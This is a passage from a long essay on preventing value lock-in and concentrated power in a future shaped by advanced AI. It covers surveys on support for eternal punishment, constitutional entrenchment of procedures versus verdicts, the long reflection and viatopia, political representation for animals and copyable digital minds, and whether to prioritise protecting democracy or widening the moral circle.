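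Someone who accepts all this might still want power because they think nobody else shares their values. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that seeking power for this reason makes most sense if people would never come to agree about values, and in that case one person can achieve very little. They imagine someone with a billionth of the world's power who increases it a hundredfold, which in their example raises the value of the future by about one part in a million. If many people would eventually agree, much more of the future's value is within reach, and the same person could probably do more good by helping everyone to survive and decide well. This argument applies to ordinary ambitious people, but it is much less reassuring about someone who already runs a government or a leading AI company and could realistically take control of everything.

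One reader of the work by Althaus and co-authors thought it overemphasized rulers' values. He argued that the Mongols and the European colonial powers did enormous harm mainly because their victims could not fight back. Any powerful ruler's values may change, so keeping the ruler benevolent requires other people to have some influence over him, and influence over a ruler who doesn't want it is a form of power. One of the authors replied that equal power can lead to costly wars, and that the world was unusually peaceful between about 1990 and 2015, when the United States was dominant. Both points are plausible, but the reply assumes that the dominant country keeps its good values, which is a lot to assume of a ruler who might last for millions of years.

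### What people say about eternal punishment

A cruel ruler could inflict suffering as well as waste resources. Althaus and co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia about whether some people deserve to suffer forever. They asked, for example, whether people should create hell if it didn't exist, and whether participants would create a system that made deserving people feel unbearable pain forever.

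The researchers kept only 1,084 participants, about 35%. They removed people who failed attention checks, said they had not answered honestly, gave impossible birth years or gave percentages that clearly didn't add up. To count as a "consistent and concerning" supporter of creating hell, a participant had to agree with the idea, choose "forever" as the length of the punishment, and say that at least 1% of people deserved it.

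The share who met this standard was 11 to 14% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Support was moderately correlated with sadism and measures of fanaticism, which fits the worry that the people most likely to seize power are also the most likely to want extreme punishment.

Online surveys about strange hypotheticals are unreliable, and readers disputed these results. One noticed a table in which a quarter of Chinese participants apparently thought that at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal unbearable pain. An author explained that the table included people who had failed the quality checks, and that the figure fell to 10% after filtering. The reader replied that such a large drop suggested the Chinese participants had been less careful overall, so even their filtered answers might be less trustworthy than the American and British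 ones.

Clare Harris, who analysed the data, answered that people clicking at random would rarely meet the main standard, and that the results were similar without the attention checks. Someone choosing at random has a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing and a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "forever". Together that is less than 4%, well below the reported figures, even before counting the question about who deserves it. But careless people don't always click at random. "Forever" was the last of the eleven options, so someone who kept choosing the last answer could easily look like a consistent supporter of hell. The participants also weren't representative of their countries, and translation may have changed what some questions meant. The survey is reasonable evidence that some people hold these views, but much weaker evidence about how many do or which countries have more of them.

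If 20% of people would create hell, a randomly chosen ruler would have a 20% chance of being one of them. Dividing the universe equally would be no safer on a linear view, where twice as much hell is twice as bad, because those people would almost certainly control a fifth of it. A majority vote could prevent both outcomes if the other 80% objected and could enforce their decision.

But the survey also gives a reason not to trust majorities. More than half of the participants who remained after filtering said that at least 1% of humanity, about 80 million people today, deserves unbearable pain forever. Many of them might be thinking only of the worst criminals, and might never vote to inflict such pain. Still, if a majority did want such punishments, elections alone would not prevent them, and the victims would need rights that no majority could take away.

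### A future led by China's Communist Party

In an essay, a writer on AI policy compares a future led by China's Communist Party with one led by the United States. The writer does not assume that the party is especially well-meaning, but the comparison shows how someone who cares mainly about welfare might weigh a fairly competent autocracy against a liberal democracy.

The writer thinks some common objections to the party matter less over very long periods. Its persecution of minorities such as the Uyghurs is deeply tragic, but would affect a tiny fraction of all the people who might ever live. The party might also relax some controls once advanced AI had made rebellion impossible, and AI could prevent economic disasters like the Great Leap Forward. The average person in such a future might therefore live quite well.

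The writer concedes that secure autocracies have rarely become more relaxed, and that free speech is worth less if it can't change anything. The argument about minorities treats persecution as a single event with a fixed number of victims, but a regime that learns to get rid of inconvenient groups may do it again, perhaps to digital minds.

Despite this fairly favourable picture, the writer prefers a liberal future, mainly because the best futures may require moral ideas that nobody has thought of yet. Many recent ideas about the interests of women, minorities and animals spread from the West, and the writer expects a pluralistic society to take strange new moral ideas more seriously. The argument is not about Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and has become a liberal democracy.

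In MacAskill's argument, the autocrat is the risky option and the free society is the safe but mediocre one. In this essay, the autocracy offers most people a decent life but little chance of anything better, while the free society has a higher chance of excellence. Suppose the autocracy would achieve 5% of the maximum for certain, and a free society has a 15% chance of achieving 90% and otherwise achieves 3%. The free society's expected value is then about 16%, about three times as high. So caring about the chance of a near-best future favours whichever society is more likely to produce one, which need not be the autocracy.

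The writer also expects a Chinese lead to make an AI catastrophe more likely, because most research on preventing AI systems from taking control has happened in the West and a narrow lead would leave little time for caution. Central control might reduce competition between Chinese companies, but the writer thinks this benefit would be fairly small. The effect on the risk of war is too uncertain to favour either side.

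One commenter thought they might slightly prefer the Chinese future, despite their family's history with the party. They said that belief in eternal divine punishment is more common in the West, and feared that Western groups might use AI to break away and found space colonies under their own rules. They also doubted that Western government would survive advanced AI. One of the survey's authors replied that around 16 to 19% of Chinese participants consistently supported eternal punishment, compared with 10 to 14% of Americans. The Chinese data are disputed, so this difference shouldn't count for much, and the leaders of either country may have quite different views from its public.

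The worry about colonies is harder to dismiss, because a free society that let every group leave with enough computing power to create billions of minds would be trusting all of those groups not to torture the minds they created. The party might prevent such colonies, but only by keeping enough control that its own leaders could torture minds on a much larger scale.

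## Protecting free institutions without freezing today's values

Making free institutions permanent to prevent one ruler from controlling the future would still be value lock-in. A constitution that nobody could change might guarantee elections and free speech for a million years while denying pigs and digital minds any protection.

MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox". In a passage Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, he argues that people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. But on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said we shouldn't lock in the Western values we happen to have or think that moral progress is over.

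### Entrenching procedures and entrenching verdicts

One way out of the paradox is to entrench procedures for making and revising decisions, such as regular elections, but not verdicts on particular questions, such as whether farmers may keep hens in cages. If a society makes it almost impossible to abolish elections but settles everything else by ordinary law, later generations can still change their minds about cages.

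The founders of the United States entrenched both verdicts and procedures. They protected a terrible verdict by agreeing that no constitutional amendment before 1808 could let Congress ban the import of slaves. That protection lasted only about twenty years, and Congress banned the trade from the first day it could. The founders also agreed that no state could lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, which protects a procedure and has no end date. California now has more than sixty times as many people as Wyoming but the same number of senators. Thinly populated states often depend heavily on farming, so this procedure probably makes it harder to pass national laws that protect farm animals.

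A bad procedure does less harm if people have another way to change it. In March 2023 a reader of Schliesser's post complained that elections for Wisconsin's state legislature had little to do with what voters wanted, and saw no way to change this. But voters elect the state's supreme court separately, and nine months later the court threw out the electoral district maps.

The distinction is harder to apply to rights. The legal scholar John Hart Ely argued in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) that courts should concentrate on keeping the political process open and fair, and leave most questions of value to elected legislatures. Free speech and the right to form parties fit this approach well. People can't correct mistakes without them, so a society can entrench them without claiming to know which policies are right.

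Property rights are hard to entrench without also entrenching today's values. In the Dred Scott case of 1857, the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not ban slavery in the western territories, partly because a ban would take away slaveholders' property without due process of law. Whether a right to property protects slavery depends on what the law allows people to own. If a government entrenched property rights today, while animals are property, a later government might be unable to free them without compensating their owners.

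Even the right to vote depends on a judgment about who should have it. "One adult, one vote" is a procedure, but it is based on the assumption that only humans belong to the community. The distinction between procedures and moral judgments is useful, but it can't make a constitution neutral about the moral circle.

Germany's constitution, for example, has a clause that, on paper, permanently protects human dignity and the basic principles of democracy from amendment. Germany added animal protection to the constitution in 2002, but the clause doesn't cover it, so two-thirds majorities in both chambers of parliament could remove it.

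Making change harder also delays good changes. Suppose 20% of voters support legal rights for pigs, and support rises by one percentage point every three years. Half of voters would support them after 90 years, but two-thirds only after 140. If values became fixed after a century, pigs would gain rights under simple majority rule but never under a two-thirds rule. A society could instead let a simple majority extend protection to new beings but require two-thirds to withdraw it. Mistaken extensions would then be harder to reverse. A company might win rights for a chatbot that felt nothing, and most voters could regret this for decades before two-thirds agreed to withdraw them.

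### A morally exploratory world

MacAskill would rather keep many values alive than choose which to entrench. According to The Philanthropist's *William MacAskill’s latest book is an argument for long-life philanthropy* (2023), he thinks we live in an "age of plasticity", before technologies and values become rigid. He wants a "morally exploratory" world, where better norms and institutions are more likely to prevail over time.

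Such a world would need free speech, so that good arguments can spread, and a variety of cultures and political systems. Governments would have to avoid even small-scale lock-ins. MacAskill also suggests international norms or laws to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one firm from dominating a market.

Another of his ideas is the charter city, which has different laws from the country around it. Quillette's *The Problem with Longtermism* (2022) quotes his suggestion that there could be one for almost every social structure, including Marxist and environmentalist cities, to find out which produces the best society. The article objects that a city is not a blank slate for social engineers, and that treating it as a laboratory goes against centuries of experience with democracy.

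This objection is strong if planners impose experiments on people, but weaker if residents choose the city, govern it themselves and can leave. Even then the results would be hard to interpret. People who move to a Marxist city probably like Marxism already, so their happiness there would not show that anyone else would like it. Comparing the residents' lives would also leave out how each city treated animals such as hens.

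Hanson supports more political experiments but thinks other parts of MacAskill's plan could cause the lock-in MacAskill fears. A body strong enough to limit the size of nations, or to hold back competition between values, could also impose its own values. Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster under such a body than under open competition. MacAskill worries that, without any limits, the ideologies that build the strongest armies will suppress the rest. Countries could try to avoid both dangers by agreeing to enforce limits on one another without a central authority, but the agreement would be weakest against the most powerful country, which is the one most in need of restraint.

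MacAskill sees another benefit in openly ruling out lock-in. If everyone knows that nobody will be able to impose their values permanently, they have no reason to rush to do so first by neglecting AI safety or using military force. Schliesser, who quotes this passage, thinks people will be suspicious because they may expect MacAskill to promote aims that go against their consciences. He gives MacAskill's views on human enhancement as an example. Promising not to lock in values would slow the race only if rivals believed the promise, so longtermists would have to earn the trust of people who dislike much of what they stand for.

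### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a long reflection, a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, debates its values before taking irreversible steps. MacAskill thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before locking in any values or spreading to other stars.

Goldstein and Salib call this "faint-hearted" liberalism because it sounds liberal but could be illiberal in practice. Free societies tend to grow, and growth changes them radically. At 3% a year, an economy becomes more than 360 times as large in 200 years. Goldstein and Salib argue that a society could spend those 200 years preparing for such a change only if it first stopped the change. They ask whether this would require bans on space settlement and AI development.

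A supporter could reply that a long reflection has to prevent only irreversible steps. People could grow much richer and cure many diseases while they put off claiming other galaxies. A shorter reflection would also help, since an economy growing at 3% a year doesn't double in 20 years. But if AI raised growth to 30% a year, the economy would become about 190 times as large in that time, and people might have to make irreversible decisions long before they finished reflecting.

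Enforcement is a bigger problem for the proposal. Suppose 200 governments agree not to send ships beyond the solar system, and each has a 0.1% chance of breaking the agreement each year. The chance that they all keep it for 200 years is practically zero. For that chance to reach about two-thirds, each government's yearly chance of cheating would have to fall to 0.001%. That would probably take a world authority that could inspect every launch site, and Caplan's worry about world government would apply to it.

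Goldstein and Salib would rather give out clear, medium-sized property rights in space, even on a first-come basis, and let people trade them. They point out that Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor US Steel dominates world markets today. But American courts broke up Standard Oil, and no court could easily break up a company that owned a galaxy millions of light years away.

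They also consider two milder versions of the long reflection. If free societies have already been reflecting for centuries through politics and markets, it isn't clear what the proposal adds. Someone could answer that parliaments spend very little time on what makes a life good or which beings matter, and that a society could deliberately spend more.

Alternatively, a superintelligent AI could do the reflecting and fit millions of years of human thought into an hour. Forcing people to obey its conclusions would be illiberal. Goldstein and Salib suspect it might not persuade many people if it could only argue for them in public like anyone else. Its arguments could still be valuable. Abolitionists failed to persuade most people for generations, and a tireless critic with better arguments might have persuaded them sooner.

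### Viatopia

MacAskill now prefers a broader idea, viatopia, of which the long reflection is one version. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he describes it as a stage on the way to a near-best future. People can aim for this stage without knowing what that future will be. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do can still see that a good education will keep her options open.

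He contrasts this with utopianism, which aims at an ideal final society, and with Popper's approach of solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks utopias have a bad record because each generation's perfect society has looked dreadful to its descendants. He also doubts that solving problems one at a time will be enough when superintelligence creates many huge problems at once. People will need some way to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser first.

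His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes things that help with almost any goal, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. To help society choose its direction, he adds that people should keep many futures possible, reflect on their values, and debate in ways that favor better arguments. The structures that make this possible should also be hard to overturn. That brings back the lock-in paradox, because the structures may have flaws that only later generations can see.

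Goldstein and Salib object that viatopia might justify a reckless takeover. In MacAskill's formal definition, a viatopia has an expected value of at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A free society might fall just short of this threshold, and a coup that would probably fail might be the only way to reach it. MacAskill could reply that a society about to attempt such a coup is even further from viatopia, because the coup's likely failure gives it a low expected value. But if we choose between the options by expected value, the 50% threshold adds nothing to the decision.

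In practice the two sides agree on a lot. Goldstein and Salib approve of MacAskill's proposals to prevent AI-enabled coups, give citizens access to superintelligent advisers and extend the rule of law to space. The two sides disagree more about whether free societies need a plan. Goldstein and Salib compare longtermists to Marx, who identified real problems with industrial capitalism but did not foresee how markets and elected governments would deal with them. MacAskill thinks superintelligence will change the world too quickly for people to solve problems as they arise. The example of Marx is not very reassuring, because he published the first volume of *Capital* in 1867 and many European countries took until the middle of the twentieth century to build their welfare states. If AI transforms the economy within ten years, voters may get only two or three elections in which to respond.

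### Values that reflection might not improve

These proposals rely on people's values improving when they have time and freedom to think. Althaus worries that some people's values would not improve. Fanatical ideologies usually forbid their followers to question them, so a fanatic with a superintelligent adviser might use it to make the world fit his beliefs instead of testing them. Some cruel people dislike their urges and would remove them if they could, but others see empathy as a weakness and might stay cruel however long they reflected.

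Althaus is less worried about ordinary selfishness, because most people care at least a little about animals and better technology could let people be kind with little sacrifice. A selfish person who is indifferent to suffering might also accept a small payment to cause less of it, but someone who wants others to suffer is much harder to bargain with. A critic replied that technology doesn't reliably make people behave better, since factory farming gave people cheaper meat but did more moral harm.

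If Althaus is right, a free society may have good reason to entrench at least one rule, a ban on creating minds in order to torture them. People with very different moral views could accept it, so later generations would be unlikely to regret it, and leaving the question open could do enormous harm. But the ban would have to cover every colony and private computer, and its inspectors would need powers that liberals have good reason to fear.

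### A political voice for animals

A ban on deliberate cruelty would do little for farmed animals, because their owners aim to produce meat, not to cause suffering. Some philosophers therefore want to give animals political standing. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka propose making domesticated animals citizens. Humans brought these animals into their societies and bred them to depend on people, so Donaldson and Kymlicka think dogs, cows and hens belong to the community and that its laws should serve them too.

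People with severe mental disabilities are citizens even if they cannot follow politics, and those who know them well can help to express what they want. Donaldson and Kymlicka think humans could do the same for domesticated animals, which would be citizens but would not vote. They would treat wild animals more like foreign nations, with a right to their own territory. Animals such as pigeons and rats, which live among people without being in their care, would be residents but not full citizens.

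Granting animals citizenship would end most animal farming, since nobody may kill a citizen for food. It also works better for some animals than for others, because an owner may know very well what a dog wants, but nobody knows each bird in a barn of 50,000.

The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane relies less on personal relationships and argues in *Sentientist Politics* (2018) that legislatures should include dedicated representatives for animals. They would make the most difference in close votes. If 48 members of a parliament support a ban on cages and 52 oppose it, five extra members voting for the animals would pass it. If the split were 37 to 63, as in the Swiss vote on farm standards, passing the ban would take 27 extra members.

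Humans would have to create these seats, and voters who refuse to ban cages are unlikely to appoint representatives who will ban them. Voters might agree in principle to give animals a voice before they thought about particular laws, but they could also change their minds. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and appointed nobody to replace him when his term ended in 2006. Animals, like future people, could not punish politicians for ending their representation.

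Constitutional protection is harder to remove without public notice. Until 2002, Germany's constitution protected freedom of research, art and religion but did not mention animals, so animal welfare laws were at a disadvantage when they conflicted with these freedoms. An amendment that year gave judges a constitutional reason to side with the animals. But judges still decide how much weight to give that reason, and factory farming continues in Germany.

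### Votes for beings that can be copied

Some digital minds might be able to vote for themselves, but anyone who could easily copy them could create voters. A cap on the AI share of the vote, one of Goldstein and Salib's suggestions, would only partly solve this. If AI systems cast the full 20% of votes allowed under a cap, and humans split 55 to 45, the leading side would have 44% of all votes from humans and the other side 36%. A company whose copies made up nine-tenths of the AI electorate would control another 18%, enough to give the losing side 54%.

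Goldstein and Salib also mention that the law could require new AI systems to differ randomly in their political views, so that nobody could manufacture a bloc of loyal voters. It might instead require their makers to install basic liberal values. The random rule leaves more room for moral change, because if every new AI voter had to start with the liberal values of 2026, a growing part of the electorate would share any mistakes in those values.

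They think many of these rules should be constitutional, so that an ordinary majority could not change them. This would stop a temporary majority from abolishing the cap and then flooding the electorate with copies. But if the cap were unfair to AI systems, they would never have enough votes to remove it. A rule that lapsed every twenty years unless humans and AI systems each voted to renew it would avoid this, but would also give either side a regular chance to threaten the whole arrangement.

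Goldstein and Salib say the best design depends partly on whether AI systems have morally relevant wellbeing. Like hens, simple digital minds that can suffer but cannot understand politics would need someone to represent them.

### Protecting democracy or widening the moral circle

Schmidt and Barrett think the case for longtermism is more robust for institutions than for individual actions. This is a reason for people who want to improve the long-term future to take the decline of democracy seriously.

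*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), published by V-Dem, found that 74% of the world's people, about 6 billion, lived in autocracies at the end of 2025, up from 50% in 2005. The share living in liberal democracies fell from 17% to 7%. The report counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, and now classifies the United States as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal one.

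These figures depend on some close decisions. Nord and colleagues think 13 of the democracies could be autocracies and eight of the autocracies could be democracies. The figures also depend heavily on how large countries are classified. Our World in Data reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India alone has 1.4 billion people. If India counted as a democracy, the share of people in autocracies would be about 57%, still higher than in 2005.

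The best-known case for working on the moral circle instead comes from Jacy Reese Anthis, co-founder of the Sentience Institute. In *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, Anthis (2018) compares it with AI alignment rather than with protecting democracy, but much of the argument applies to both. Anthis expects people in the far future to care about elephants and chimpanzees, but worries about strange or simple minds, such as an asteroid-mining program with no face to show that it suffers. Anthis doesn't expect factory farming to last, because it is inefficient, but fears that people will find similar uses for digital minds.

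Anthis also doubts that keeping options open is good in itself, because it helps only if the people who eventually choose will choose well. Anyone who assumes they will is already assuming that the future will be good. The same doubt applies to viatopia and democracy, since a free society that keeps every option open might still choose to exploit digital minds.

A simple model with invented numbers shows what the choice of priority depends on. Suppose the future has a 50% chance of being free, and a free society has a 20% chance of including all moral patients. A free and inclusive future is worth 100, and an unfree one zero.

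| Value of a free future that excludes many moral patients | Gain from one more percentage point of freedom | Gain from one more percentage point of inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

The two gains are equal when a free but exclusive future is worth about 23. Someone who thinks such a future would still be fairly good should protect democracy, and someone who thinks the excluded beings would suffer terribly should try to widen the moral circle. Anthis thinks the expected value of the far future is close to zero, so it makes sense that Anthis puts the moral circle first.

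The model assumes that a one-percentage-point change in each takes the same resources. Anthis argues that work on the moral circle is neglected, and in 2018 knew of only one effective altruism organisation explicitly devoted to it, the Sentience Institute. People have a selfish reason to work on AI alignment, as they do to defend their own right to vote, but most have no such reason to help a computer program that mines asteroids. But Anthis concedes that changing attitudes is probably harder than technical research.

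A commenter on the forum version of *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion* thought that if we work backwards from possible AI dystopias, we find relatively few in which a wider moral circle would have been crucial. Anthis disagrees, because the moral circle also matters if AI develops slowly or never becomes powerful enough to take over.

Christiano (2013), in *Against moral advocacy*, goes further and says that changing society's long-term values would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible. His examples include making people care more about animals, God or their ancestors. This is awkward for animal advocates because a missionary could use the advocates' reasoning to justify spreading a religion. Protecting democracy partly avoids this problem, since vegans, farmers and missionaries can all want fair elections.

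Anthis accepts that promoting one's own values can be uncooperative but thinks this is a weak objection to widening the moral circle. People may hold tightly to their religion, but Anthis has never heard anyone say they like to keep their moral circle small. People probably don't say this in conversation, but the votes in Switzerland and Denver suggest that they resist more when including others means giving something up.

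Advocates may not need to convince most people, though. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* suggests that persuading a small minority could bring much of the benefit, because the minority can start with the cheapest ways to reduce suffering, such as stunning animals before slaughter. This is much easier in a country where the minority is free to campaign.

That gives animal advocates a reason of their own to worry about the decline of democracy. Nord and colleagues found that freedom of expression got substantially worse in 44 countries between 2015 and 2025 and better in only 11. In the decade before 2000, it had improved in 52 and worsened in five. Once a government silences its critics, people who want to help animals may have to do what the activist in Uganda does and ask only for changes that will not attract the state's attention.
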